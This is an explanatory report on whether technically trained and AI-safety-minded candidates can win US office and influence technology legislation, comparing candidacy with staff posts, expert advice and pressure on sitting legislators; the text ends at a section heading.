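# Can technically expert candidates win office and shape technology legislation?

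## From candidacy to law: the stages and the people involved

A technically expert candidate is a person who runs for public office with a degree or career in natural science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine. American campaign groups often count doctors and nurses as "STEM" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) candidates. Few engineers or natural scientists sit in Congress. In the 119th Congress, whose term ends in January 2027, 187 of 541 members (including non-voting delegates) hold law degrees, while at most 15 have worked as engineers, physicists, chemists or geologists. These figures come from *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research agency.

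Some donors and campaigners want more technical people in office because they expect legislators who understand a technology to write better law about it. Others back single-issue candidates, whose campaign, funding or public identity rests mainly on one policy question, such as the regulation of artificial intelligence. People with the same aims also work as legislators' aides, serve on expert panels, or press sitting politicians. Most of the evidence on what works comes from the United States. An American who wants to change a law from inside Congress must decide to run, raise money early, win a primary, win a general election and get a seat on a useful committee. The bill then needs a committee vote, a floor vote in each chamber and the president's signature.

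### From entry to election day

The number of scientists who run for office rises and falls with the political mood. In *Political Scientists*, Motta profiled nearly 200 people with STEM backgrounds who ran for Congress in 2018, a record number at the time, and found that three quarters were running for Congress for the first time. Before the 2026 midterms, 314 Action, a group that trains and funds Democrats with scientific backgrounds, received nearly three times its usual number of applications, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Cuts to federal science agencies seem to have prompted many of the Democrats to run, while one Republican scientist in Illinois cited energy independence.

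Candidates must next raise money, months before most voters pay attention. They need it to hire staff and to convince larger donors that the campaign is serious. Early fundraising helps explain why Congress has so many lawyers. *Paths to Power* (Chinoy and Ma, 2019) traced the career of every House member and drew on research by the political scientists Adam Bonica and Maya Sen, who found that lawyers win more often largely because they raise more money early, from other lawyers and well-off professionals. Few laboratory scientists have a similar network of donors.

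Outside groups can fill part of the gap. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on a race but may not coordinate with the candidate. Other committees give directly to candidates, within legal limits. Giagnorio (2026), in *MEMO*, put the 314 Action Fund's investment in STEM candidates for the 2026 elections at more than $22 million, the most in the group's ten-year history.

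The primary is the election in which a party's voters choose its candidate for the general election. It ends more campaigns than any later vote because a primary with eight candidates eliminates seven, while the general election usually eliminates one serious contender. Many districts also lean so far toward one party that the primary in effect picks the member. Newcomers tend to look for an open seat, where the current holder is not running, because sitting House members who seek another term have historically won about nine times in ten. Incumbents do sometimes lose, as Bill Cassidy, a physician who chaired the Senate's health committee, did in a Republican primary in May 2026.

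Party mostly decides the general election. First-time winners made up 14% of the House in January 2025. After the Democratic wave of November 2026, many retirements and a round of redistricting, that share will be roughly a quarter in January 2027, according to Raw Story's *House poises for 'bold' shakeup* (2026). Scientists and doctors benefited from the same wave. Of the 17 House candidates the 314 Action Fund backed, 14 won, according to Wired reporting relayed in Political Wire's *The Blue Tsunami Swept Doctors and Scientists Into Office* (2026). But the fund is a national group that chose whom to support, so this success rate can't be applied to everyone who entered.

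The Congressional Research Service found that 305 House members, or 70%, had won elected office before reaching Congress, and that 210 had served in a state or territorial legislature. Amish Shah, an emergency physician who took a U.S. House seat in Arizona from the Republicans in 2026, had earlier served in that state's legislature.

### From committee seat to signature

New members take office in January, and their party decides which committees they join. According to Ratevosian (2026) in *28 newly elected members of congress you should know in global health*, the choice depends on the interests of the district and state, professional experience, relations with party leaders and colleagues, the member's wishes, and which seats are free. A doctorate in computer science therefore helps a member get onto a technology committee but does not guarantee a place.

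A member's committee assignment matters because most bills stop in committee without a vote. Members introduce more than ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred become law. Each bill goes to the committee that handles its subject, called the committee of jurisdiction. The chair can stop a bill by leaving it off the schedule for a hearing and for the markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. Political scientists use the Legislative Effectiveness Score to measure how far each member's bills advance.

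Several committees share technology policy, according to *Midterms 2026* (Daniel, 2026). The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee oversees the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. House Energy and Commerce oversees the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, but it also handles energy, public health and many other subjects. In the Senate, the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee covers many of the same subjects as the House Science Committee. These are all authorizing committees, which write policy and can specify an amount for a program, but agencies treat that amount as a recommendation. The appropriations committees set binding budgets, so a member who wants a new federal office for testing AI systems needs allies on both kinds of committee.

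The party that controls a chamber chairs its committees. When control changes, the new chair is usually the person who was the party's ranking member (its senior member on the committee) while it was in the minority. A newcomer who unseats a chair does not inherit the post, which goes to someone already in Congress. The day after the November 2026 election, Zoe Lofgren, a lawyer who entered the House in 1995, announced that she would seek the Science Committee chair, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026).

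A bill that clears committee still needs floor time, which the majority's leaders control in the House. Senate rules have long required 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most bills. Both chambers must pass the same text. Many small measures get through Congress only as part of a large bill that members feel obliged to pass, such as the annual defense authorization. The president can then sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Knurick (2026) points out in *The STEM Swing* that this last step will matter a great deal in 2027, because Democrats won both chambers while Donald Trump remains president.

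### State legislatures and party-list parliaments

The fifty state legislatures follow broadly the same sequence, with a governor in place of the president, but the cost of winning a seat varies widely. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members for about 1.4 million people, so a candidate can knock on a large share of the doors in the district. Members earn $200 for a two-year term. California has 120 legislators for some 39 million people and pays them a full-time salary. Each state senator there represents about a million residents, more than a U.S. House member does, and a contested race can cost over a million dollars. Low pay also excludes people who need a salary to live on. The political scientist Jake Grumbach told Chinoy and Ma that state politicians are often "local economic elites and corporate titans".

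States can also move faster. Many legislatures meet for only a few months a year, and the regular session in Texas lasts 140 days every other year, so a bill there passes quickly or waits for the next session. A state seat may seem the better choice for someone who wants to pass a technology law soon. The risk is preemption, in which a single act of Congress can override state laws on the same subject, including laws that took several legislatures years to write.

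In a party-list system such as the Netherlands', voters choose among the parties' lists of candidates, and each party receives seats in proportion to its national vote. An engineer who wants a seat has to persuade a party to place them high on its list. Personal fundraising matters much less, and there is no American-style primary. A small single-issue party can enter the lower house with under 1% of the vote, because the house has 150 seats and no threshold beyond the votes needed to win one. Members mostly vote with their party, and the cabinet drafts most of the bills that pass, so a member's influence depends more on whether their party is in the governing coalition than on a committee chair's support.

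The mix of occupations in legislatures also differs between countries. More than a third of United States House members had law degrees in 2019, compared with about 13% of Britain's Parliament, while lawyers made up less than 10% of the legislatures of Sweden, France and Denmark. American findings about who can raise money or win a primary may not hold in those countries.

### Who counts as technically expert

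Counts of technical people in office vary widely by source. After the 2018 midterms, Axios' *Midterms send STEM specialists to Congress* (2018) reported "at least 7" new members with STEM backgrounds. Offord (2018), in *Scientists Win First-Time Runs for Congress, Senate*, counted more than 10 winners, some of them long-serving politicians. IFL Science listed 18 new "scientists", but the biologist who writes the blog Why Evolution Is True rejected several of them in *Eighteen new scientists elected to Congress* (2018). One was Kevin Hern of Oklahoma, who has an engineering degree and worked in aerospace and computer programming before a career with McDonald's.

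The House Library still counts Hern as an engineer because it requires only a degree in the subject. The Clerk of the House's *Engineers in the United States House of Representatives* (2025) lists 21 engineers by that test in July 2025, 14 of them Republicans. The Congressional Research Service, which counts by occupation, found nine. A degree from decades ago may leave little working knowledge of current technology, but a count by occupation misses people who trained seriously and then went into business or law.

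Counting medical professionals as technical experts changes the totals most. Including physicians, dentists, nurses, pharmacists and one optometrist triples the share of members of Congress with technical expertise. The House Library's separate list, *Medical Professionals in the United States House of Representatives* (Clerk of the House, 2025), also includes psychologists.

| Body and date | Who counts | Number | Source |
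| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congress, January 2025 | Worked as engineer, physicist, chemist or geologist | Up to 15 of 541 (2.8%) | Congressional Research Service |
| Congress, January 2025 | The same, plus the medical occupations named above | Up to 46 of 541 (8.5%) | Congressional Research Service |
| House only, January 2025 | Worked as engineer | 9 | Congressional Research Service |
| House only, July 2025 | Holds an engineering degree | 21 | Clerk of the House |

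("Up to", because one person can appear under two occupations.)

The main source for the states is the Scientists in State Politics database, which the Eagleton Institute of Politics at Rutgers University launched in 2021. At launch, it listed about 3% of state legislators as scientists, engineers or healthcare professionals, according to The Daily Targum's *Rutgers' Eagleton Institute of Politics launches new database* (2021). Under the entry rules in the Eagleton Science and Politics Initiative's *Scientists in State Politics* (2023), scientists and engineers need a master's degree or doctorate, and healthcare professionals need a professional degree or a bachelor's degree in nursing. The rules would therefore exclude a programmer with twenty years in industry and only a bachelor's degree, but include a new graduate with a bachelor's degree in nursing. In practice, the 2023 entries also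 include psychologists, chiropractors and people with degrees in public health.

The share had reached 4% by 2023, according to the Eagleton Science and Politics Program's *4 percent of State Legislators Nationwide Bring Scientific Expertise to the Job* (2023). It then appeared to drop sharply, from 309 legislators (4.09%) in September 2024 to 231 of 7,523 (3.07%) in March 2025, according to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025).

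That drop of a quarter is doubtful. The lab's categories for March 2025 add up to 287 people: 193 healthcare professionals, 72 scientists and 22 engineers. Its breakdown by sex adds up to the headline total of 231, but includes only 137 healthcare professionals. The 56 missing people nearly match a group of 57 "other healthcare professionals", which includes public health and mental health specialists, so the headline total probably leaves this group out. With them included, the share is 3.8% and the fall is about 7%. Scientists and engineers matter more for technology policy, and their numbers fell only slightly, from 74 to 72 and from 26 to 22. Together they hold about one in 80 state seats.

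The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will have a record number of doctors, nurses and scientists, according to WNYC's *The Democratic 'STEM' Wave Sends Record Number of Healthcare Professionals and Scientists*. Haupt (2026), in *Meet the Doctors and Scientists Who Won in the Midterms*, mentions a mathematician from Illinois and a microbiologist from Georgia among the winners, but most of the people Knurick names are physicians and nurses, so the "STEM" record may add few people who have ever built software. Most physicians in Congress have historically been Republicans, but Democrats made significant gains in 2026, as Simmons-Duffin (2026) reported in *It was a big night for doctors to win seats in Congress*.

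### The people around the legislator

Legislators do little of this work alone. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent aides, who answer constituents, follow assigned subjects, draft bills with the chamber's lawyers and advise on votes. Committee staff work for the chair or the ranking member and usually know one field in depth. A list of House Energy and Commerce staff from Lutheran Services in America (2025) includes titles such as senior counsel, policy analyst, professional staff member and health policy fellow. Fellows are often scientists or engineers whom an outside program places in a congressional office, typically for a year. Influence through any of these jobs is the staff route. The advisory route is influence from outside these offices, through the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions; the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal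 programs; witnesses at hearings; and temporary expert commissions, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which delivered its final report in 2021. What staff and advisers achieve is disputed, but a staff job can also lead to a seat in Congress. At least 91 members of the 119th Congress once worked as congressional staff, six times the number who had worked as engineers or natural scientists.

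## The case for putting technical experts and AI safety advocates in office

Aides and advisers need a legislator to act on what they write, so the people who back technical candidates would rather put their own candidates in office. Most of these backers belong to two groups. Science campaigners want members of Congress who have worked with data and evidence. Donors concerned with AI safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems, want members who will put that problem ahead of almost everything else. The two groups make many of the same arguments about the value of holding a seat, but a candidate can have technical training without being committed to an issue, or the reverse.

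### Shaughnessy Naughton and 314 Action

Naughton, a chemist who had done breast cancer research, ran for the House in Pennsylvania in 2014 and 2016 and lost the Democratic primary both times. She blamed her inexperience and lack of access to the party's usual donors, according to The Atlantic's *Professor Smith Goes to Washington*. In 2016 she founded 314 Action, named after the first digits of pi, to give other scientists the training and donors she had lacked. She modeled it on Emily's List, which raises money for Democratic women who support abortion rights. 314 Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may lobby and take part in elections.

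Naughton argues that advising Congress was not enough, because scientists had already established that carbon emissions needed to fall and Congress had not acted. In Scientific American's *More Scientists Need to Run for Office*, she concluded that "only changing the policy makers and their priorities" could help. Many scientists stayed out of politics because they thought it would taint their work, but she told Medill (2017) that "politicians are unafraid to meddle in science." She also thinks scientists bring better habits to lawmaking. In Scientific American's *Scientists Must Become More Involved in the Political Process*, her founding statement for the group, she wrote that their training teaches them to accept uncertainty and work from evidence.

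Physicists who have served in Congress make similar arguments. Bill Foster, who designed particle accelerators before he entered the House in 2008, was surprised by how little technical and economic analysis went into even the largest bills. "They were sort of operating by the seat of their pants," he said in AAAS's *"Where's the science?" asks Congress's only PhD scientist*. Foster urges scientists to run at every level of government. He also wants Congress to hire more technical staff and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, the expert agency it defunded in 1995. Rush Holt, a physicist and former New Jersey congressman, said in *The Pandemic Issue* that he expected Covid-19 to convince the public that "they need more scientific thinking in policy-making and legislating".

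Some backers also expect scientists to be good at winning elections. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The coming science caucus?* (2017) described a hope that scientists' reputation for practical problem-solving would unite voters in Republican and Democratic districts. The 314 Action Fund, 314 Action's campaign arm, argued that "the strongest challengers aren't career politicians", according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats with science backgrounds see $12 million boost from STEM PAC* (2026).

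314 Action selects candidates for their political commitments as well as their scientific background. Naughton told the public radio network NPR in 2017 that a scientific background was the main criterion, but that the group backed only Democrats because the parties differed so much on climate change. Candidates also had to agree to certain policy positions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Trump's America, we may see more scientists running for office*. A 2026 memo from the 314 Action Fund explained that the group concentrates on primaries because they settle "what kind of Democrats get elected".

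The group has also changed the kind of expert it looks for. In 2017 Naughton particularly wanted researchers and teachers, since physicians already held a good number of seats. By late 2025 the group was running a $25 million drive to elect 100 new doctors, nurses and healthcare leaders by 2030, according to 314 Action (2025). Electing them may well improve health policy, but Foster's complaint about technical analysis also applies to software and energy, where a nurse has no special advantage.

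### What a member can do that an adviser cannot

Only a member of a legislature can introduce a bill, offer an amendment, vote, or trade that vote for something else. Eric Neyman, who writes about political giving for people worried about AI, applied this argument to Alex Bores in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). Bores is a New York state assemblyman with a master's degree in computer science who ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. His RAISE Act is a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

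Neyman saw three ways for Bores to influence federal law. Bores could get money for AI safety, perhaps as much as $1 billion, into a large spending bill. He could add safety provisions to broader AI bills or sharpen those already in them. And if public alarm or a new president made a major AI safety law possible, he could sponsor it. The first is the most doubtful, and Neyman gave no example of a new member who had won a sum like $1 billion for a cause of their own.

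Bores claimed less for himself. He told Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that the candidates in his heavily Democratic district would vote similarly, and that none was likely to cast the deciding vote on a big bill. He argued that a member with unusual experience can introduce bills that nobody else would.

The case for electing experts depends on legislators' freedom to choose what they work on. By March 2025 Bores had introduced more than half a dozen AI bills in New York, according to City & State (2025). Neyman argues that most legislators drop a bill when a rich industry mobilises against it, because they don't care enough to make powerful enemies. In New York the leaders of the two chambers decide which bills reach a vote, and Neyman says Bores used up much of his goodwill with them on the RAISE Act. An outside adviser has no such goodwill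 to draw on, and an aide can use only the boss's.

An aide's project ends when the boss loses interest, but a House member has a two-year term, and no party leader or donor can fire them before it is over. Leaders can deny a rebellious member a good committee seat or a floor vote on a bill, but they can't stop the member from reintroducing it or talking about it in public.

Members also influence each other. They vote on far more subjects than they can study, so they often follow a colleague who knows the field and shares their party's aims. In New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), Bores said he wanted to have "member-to-member conversations" about AI. Neyman predicted in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) that House Democrats would treat Bores as their expert on the issue even in his first term. There is some precedent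 for this. The House chose Jay Obernolte, a Republican and former video game developer, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, to lead its AI task force, and a host on Lawfare described them as "authoritative voices" on the subject. But leading a task force that writes a report is easier than changing colleagues' votes.

### What other politicians learn from a race

Part of the argument is that one race might influence how other politicians approach AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by AI investors and executives, promised to spend at least $10 million against Bores. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), Bores argued that his victory would show other politicians they could run on AI regulation and win despite the spending. He also warned that a defeat would have "a chilling effect" on every statehouse and congressional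 office. Neyman had heard from contacts in Washington that members were already getting advice to avoid the issue.

Bores lost the primary in June 2026 (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Politics and Politicking of AI with Assemblymember Alex Bores*). By his own reasoning, the race should have made the issue look more dangerous. Neyman thought politicians would be wrong to judge the super PAC's strength from one result, but expected them to do it anyway and to draw opposite lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss. Naughton, who is more relaxed about defeat, told ScienceAlert that losing candidates still contribute to the national debate.

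Donors can also reward politicians for past legislative fights. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, and made enemies in the technology industry before the governor vetoed it. When Wiener ran for Congress, Neyman argued in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025) that legislators are more willing to take on such fights when they know supporters will back them afterwards. He estimated that this effect accounted for about a seventh of the value of donating early to Wiener's campaign.

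### The quicker route through a state legislature

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the governor signed its narrower replacement, SB 53, in September 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Getting a law enacted took Wiener nineteen months, including a veto of the first bill. He then proposed SB 53 as a model for a national standard. Bores entered the Assembly after the 2022 election and had his own AI law by the end of 2025.

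Bores often compares the 27 laws that Congress passed in 2023 with New York's 774. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Congress passed unusually few laws that year and New York's total includes routine renewals of expiring laws. Still, a state legislator can expect to pass more bills than a member of Congress, and can amend a law that turns out badly without waiting a decade.

Naughton points out that many state and local posts are part-time, so a scientist can serve without giving up a career. One of her examples is Luz Rivas, an electrical engineer who, as a California assemblymember, wrote the law creating a system to rank heat waves and warn people about them.

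### A donor's arithmetic

Neyman also estimated the cost of raising Bores's chance of winning the primary. He put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, and guessed that $300 of advertising would gain one vote. An extra $300,000 would then gain 1,000 votes and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 per point. He lowered this estimate to $75,000 for donations on the campaign's first day, because a large opening total attracts endorsements, then raised it to $85,000 because strong fundraising might provoke opponents to spend more.

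At that price, a hundred points would cost $8.5 million. Neyman used this figure to compare small donations with other uses of the money; he did not think $8.5 million would guarantee a win. He guessed that the same sum could start about ten careers in AI policy, for example as congressional aides, and judged that Bores in Congress would do substantially more good than those ten people, though perhaps less than ten times as much.

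In April 2026, Neyman estimated that $3,500 would raise Bores's chances of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That is nearly $350,000 per point, about four times the earlier figure. By his own figures, the same money would start about 35 to 70 policy careers. He also thought a win would be worth more than he had first supposed, but he did not redo the comparison with staff jobs.

He estimates the benefit by multiplying four guesses: that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for a tenth of the importance of those decisions, that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and that the total should be doubled to account for influence outside Congress, such as a cabinet post.

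0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

The argument depends mostly on the 2% figure, which covers everything one member might achieve through bills, bargaining and persuasion. Neyman had no measurement to base it on. If the true figure were 0.2%, the benefit would be a tenth as large.

### Expertise and commitment

Campaign material tends to combine technical expertise with AI safety advocacy. The progressive group Our Revolution endorsed Bores, saying he understands AI better than almost anyone in Congress and is "actually fighting to do something" about its dangers. Bores told Tech Brew that Congress lacks people with both the background and the willingness to push difficult bills.

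He makes fairly modest claims for his background. He says it meant he "wasn't intimidated" by the subject, and that years in the industry had taught him which incentives drive companies. Such a background should help a legislator judge a lobbyist's claim that a safety test is impossible, or notice that a definition leaves out models it should cover, but it doesn't motivate anyone to spend two years on the bill.

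Neyman's list of reasons to support Bores begins with Bores's record on AI safety and ends with his degree, which Neyman calls "pretty useful" for evaluating technology bills. Wiener is a lawyer, but Neyman called SB 1047 his favourite AI safety bill, and advocates who worked on SB 53 told him that Wiener understood its technical details and helped craft them. Neyman doubted whether Wiener would still put AI first in Congress, where members get less done and have to choose priorities. He guessed that Wiener would put housing first unless AI became a major public concern.

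Obernolte shows that a legislator can understand AI and still disagree with Bores and Wiener about who should regulate it. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and co-led the task force's work on a long agenda for AI legislation, as CSIS's *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation* describes. In 2025 he supported a moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have blocked laws like those of Bores and Wiener.

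Very few candidates have both technical expertise and a commitment to AI safety. A donor who cares mainly about commitment can back a lawyer with a good record or try to persuade a sitting legislator, while one who cares mainly about expertise has to accept that the expert may reach unwelcome conclusions.

### What must be true

The case for the electoral route holds only if most of these conditions do:

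- **Cost.** The candidate has a real chance of winning, and the same money and effort would not achieve more through staff, advisers or pressure on sitting members.
- **A different outcome.** The winner does something that the next most likely winner would not have done. In a safe seat where the candidates would vote alike, nearly all the gain has to come from extra work on the chosen issue.
- **A useful position.** The member gets a relevant committee seat, or enough goodwill from party leaders to move a bill without one.
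- **Lasting priorities.** The issue stays near the top of the member's list after the election, when other causes and the next campaign compete for time.
- **Independence from donors.** Micah Lasher, a rival for the Manhattan seat, suggested in a debate that Bores would be beholden to the AI company Anthropic and a cryptocurrency billionaire, whose money was supporting him, according to Fortune (2026).
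- **Persuadable colleagues.** Other members follow the expert even when party leaders or large donors want something else.
- **Surviving state laws.** Federal law and the courts leave state AI rules in place. President Trump has already ordered the Justice Department to challenge those it considers "onerous", as The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reported.
- **An effect of training itself.** Legislators with technical backgrounds write better technology law than equally committed colleagues without them. The case for recruiting scientists and engineers needs this condition, but the case for electing committed advocates does not.

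## The case for staff posts, expert advice and pressure on sitting politicians

Some people who want better technology law think running for office is a poor way to get it. Some of them would rather place experts in legislators' offices or in agencies that answer legislators' questions. Others think it matters little where experts work, because politicians respond to voters, organised groups and campaign money whatever their advisers tell them. A movement with enough people and money can try all of these approaches. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks, recommends both staff jobs and candidacy to suitable readers. But an individual, or a donor with a fixed budget, has to choose among them.

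### Jobs close to the text of a bill

In 2013 Travis Moore, an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, had to advise his boss on a cybersecurity bill. He did not know what counted as personally identifiable information, or what it would mean for a company to anonymize data, and he found nobody on the congressional staff who could help, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. Moore later founded TechCongress, which places computer scientists and engineers in congressional offices. He describes the episode in his *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021).

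Moore estimated that fewer than twenty of Congress's nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology at the time. Twenty hires would have doubled that number, while doubling the number of engineers and natural scientists in the current Congress would take about fifteen winning campaigns.

Staff jobs also start sooner than a term in office. TechCongress closed applications for its next early-career fellowship on June 25, 2026, and the fellows begin work in January 2027, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. They need no government experience, and their duties include writing legislation and preparing for hearings. By June 25, the deadline to enter the 2026 House races had passed in most states. Someone who decided to run then would have to wait for the 2028 election and could take office in January 2029 at the earliest.

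Few applicants get fellowships, though. Moore said 865 technologists had applied to TechCongress in a single year, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announced a 2026 class of 15. If the number of applicants has held steady, fewer than one in fifty gets a place. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a larger program since 1973. Its 2024–25 class had 281 fellows, according to AAAS's *Program History*, but some work in executive agencies rather than Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with knowledge of AI or biotechnology in Congress, agencies and think tanks. More than 90% of its former fellows moved into full-time policy or government jobs, according to Binghamton University's recruitment notice *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

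The main argument for staff posts is that staff do most of the work of writing bills. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* quotes Senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that they do 95% of the detailed work of drafting and negotiating legislation. Aides also often have wide discretion. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that congressional aides come to him with no instruction except that their boss wants to "do something on AI".

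Companies will supply bill text where Congress has none of its own. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), lobbyists for AI companies have been offering draft bills to lawmakers. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An aide with technical training could ask how anyone would establish such a risk before a model is released.

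Julie Chon's career shows what a specialist can do in a staff job. She worked in finance for six years before entering politics and later joined the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. After the 2008 financial crisis, she wrote speeches for the senator leading the reform bill, helped settle his positions, and chose two outside experts to brief senators on derivatives. The resulting Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 regulated derivatives. Government employees also told 80,000 Hours of several occasions when a single appropriations committee aide raised or cut an agency's budget by $100 million or more. Neyman hoped for up to ten times as much from Bores, but these aides worked for the committee that sets the budgets.

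These are success stories, many of them from interviews and memoirs, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there is little systematic evidence on what staff contribute. Staff also work within limits that the legislator sets.

An aide can spend more of the week on technical questions than a member can. In its guide to electoral politics, 80,000 Hours warns that fundraising can take hours of a politician's day, especially in the House, where terms last two years, and that officeholders must take positions on subjects far from their own. This advantage applies mostly to committee staff, because an engineer in a member's personal office may have to handle half a dozen subjects.

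An aide whose boss loses interest can take their knowledge to another office. 80,000 Hours notes that staff elsewhere in the party come to rely on a colleague whose judgment they trust.

### Advice for members of both parties

An expert in one technology who wins a seat is still not an expert in the others. Sean Casten, who ran energy companies before he entered the House, says he can evaluate energy technologies but can't claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. In October 2026 he and four colleagues, including Foster and Obernolte, proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. Some of the best-qualified technical members of Congress therefore think it needs more advisers. Their statements appear in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte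 Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

The old OTA employed nearly 150 scientists at its peak and produced about 750 reports, most 100 to 300 pages long (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). Six Democrats and six Republicans sat on its board, so neither party controlled it. The new office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*).

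The case for such an office depends on trust across party lines. Kevin Kosar, formerly of the Congressional Research Service, now works for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He told the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, that he had sided with neither party at the research service, whereas people on the right now come to him because they know where his employer stands. The fellowship programs also try to stay neutral. TechCongress' *About Us* promises equal service to both parties and no corporate money. Horizon says it does not pursue particular policies or screen fellows for ideology. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Critics still object to private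 funding of such posts.

House Speaker Newt Gingrich and his allies eliminated the old office in their 1995 budget cuts, despite its neutrality. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, thinks it got into trouble partly because of its highly visible work on Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. Later attempts to bring it back have failed. The House put $6 million for the office in a draft budget for 2020, but the Senate took it out. A bill to revive it had 51 cosponsors in that Congress, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. The 2026 bill was introduced with about two months left to pass it and doesn't specify an amount of funding.

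Some opponents say the Government Accountability Office has already filled the gap. Its technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023, by the Brennan Center's count, and its chief scientist told Duffany that it can meet "almost any congressional S&T need". A 2025 House spending bill nevertheless proposed to cut the whole agency's budget by 49%. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional commission, proposed a law to make the team permanent, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026).

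Advisers depend on politicians to fund and use their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) identifies members' weak demand for advice as the main obstacle to rebuilding the old office. Morgan and Jon Peha, a former congressional aide, similarly thought in 2003 that Congress was unlikely to act unless people outside it mobilised.

### Changing the incentives of sitting members

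*Building a 21st Century Congress*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, urges Congress to hire more technical staff. It acknowledges that these staff will not persuade a member to accept climate science if the member's political incentives favor rejecting it, or to defy powerful people in the member's own party.

Advocates of pressure apply the same reasoning to members with technical training. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in 1974 that much of what Congress does makes sense if its members care only about re-election. A physicist and a lawyer who held the same seat would face the same voters, donors and party leaders, and would usually vote the same way. Replacing one with the other changes at most one of the 435 votes in the House, while a change in what voters punish can move dozens of members who have no ties to AI research.

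Groups on opposite sides of AI regulation spend money as if they believed this. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) sorted them by their goals and funders. Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores, takes money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one federal law to override state rules, and it has separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates. Public First, a network that takes money from Anthropic and wants binding rules for the most advanced AI, also has separate arms for each party. A candidate needs no technical training to get help from either group, and the winners Public First backed in 2026 included Wiener, a lawyer.

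Guardrails Alliance, which has money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, says its goal is to "make AI money politically toxic". That goal applies to every politician who might accept the money, including those the group never opposes. Unspent campaign money can also influence politicians who are never targeted. Leading the Future finished the 2026 elections with more than $20 million unspent and says it is looking to 2028, so a legislator weighing an AI bill next year has to consider where that money might go. It is hard to show that these threats work. Most of the politicians whom Guardrails Alliance and its allies targeted lost, but most were Republicans running in a Democratic wave.

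Campaign spending can put pressure on politicians, but it also helps decide who sits in Congress. Lobbying tries to influence members without replacing them. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million, according to Transformer. 80,000 Hours cites a study of policy disputes in which the side with more lobbyists who had once worked in government won 63% of the time, and the side with more high-ranking allies in government won 78% of the time. The first figure may simply reflect good lobbyists joining the side that is going to win, but the second suggests that it matters who holds office.

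Voters can sometimes act without a legislator. In November 2026 they went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by Gage's count. But a vote on a data center is much simpler than a law on testing AI systems, and public pressure can produce a law that misses the problem. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* gives the example of opioids. Voters wanted federal action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. The laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the rise in deaths, which continued through 2022.

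80,000 Hours also doubts that different politicians would behave alike in the same seat. Another Democrat in Wiener's safe state senate seat would probably have worked on something other than AI safety, and a typical Republican in Obernolte's district would not have led the House's AI task force. Both examples are about what a politician chose to work on. The incentive argument is more convincing about votes, as Bores conceded about his own race.

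### The risks of running

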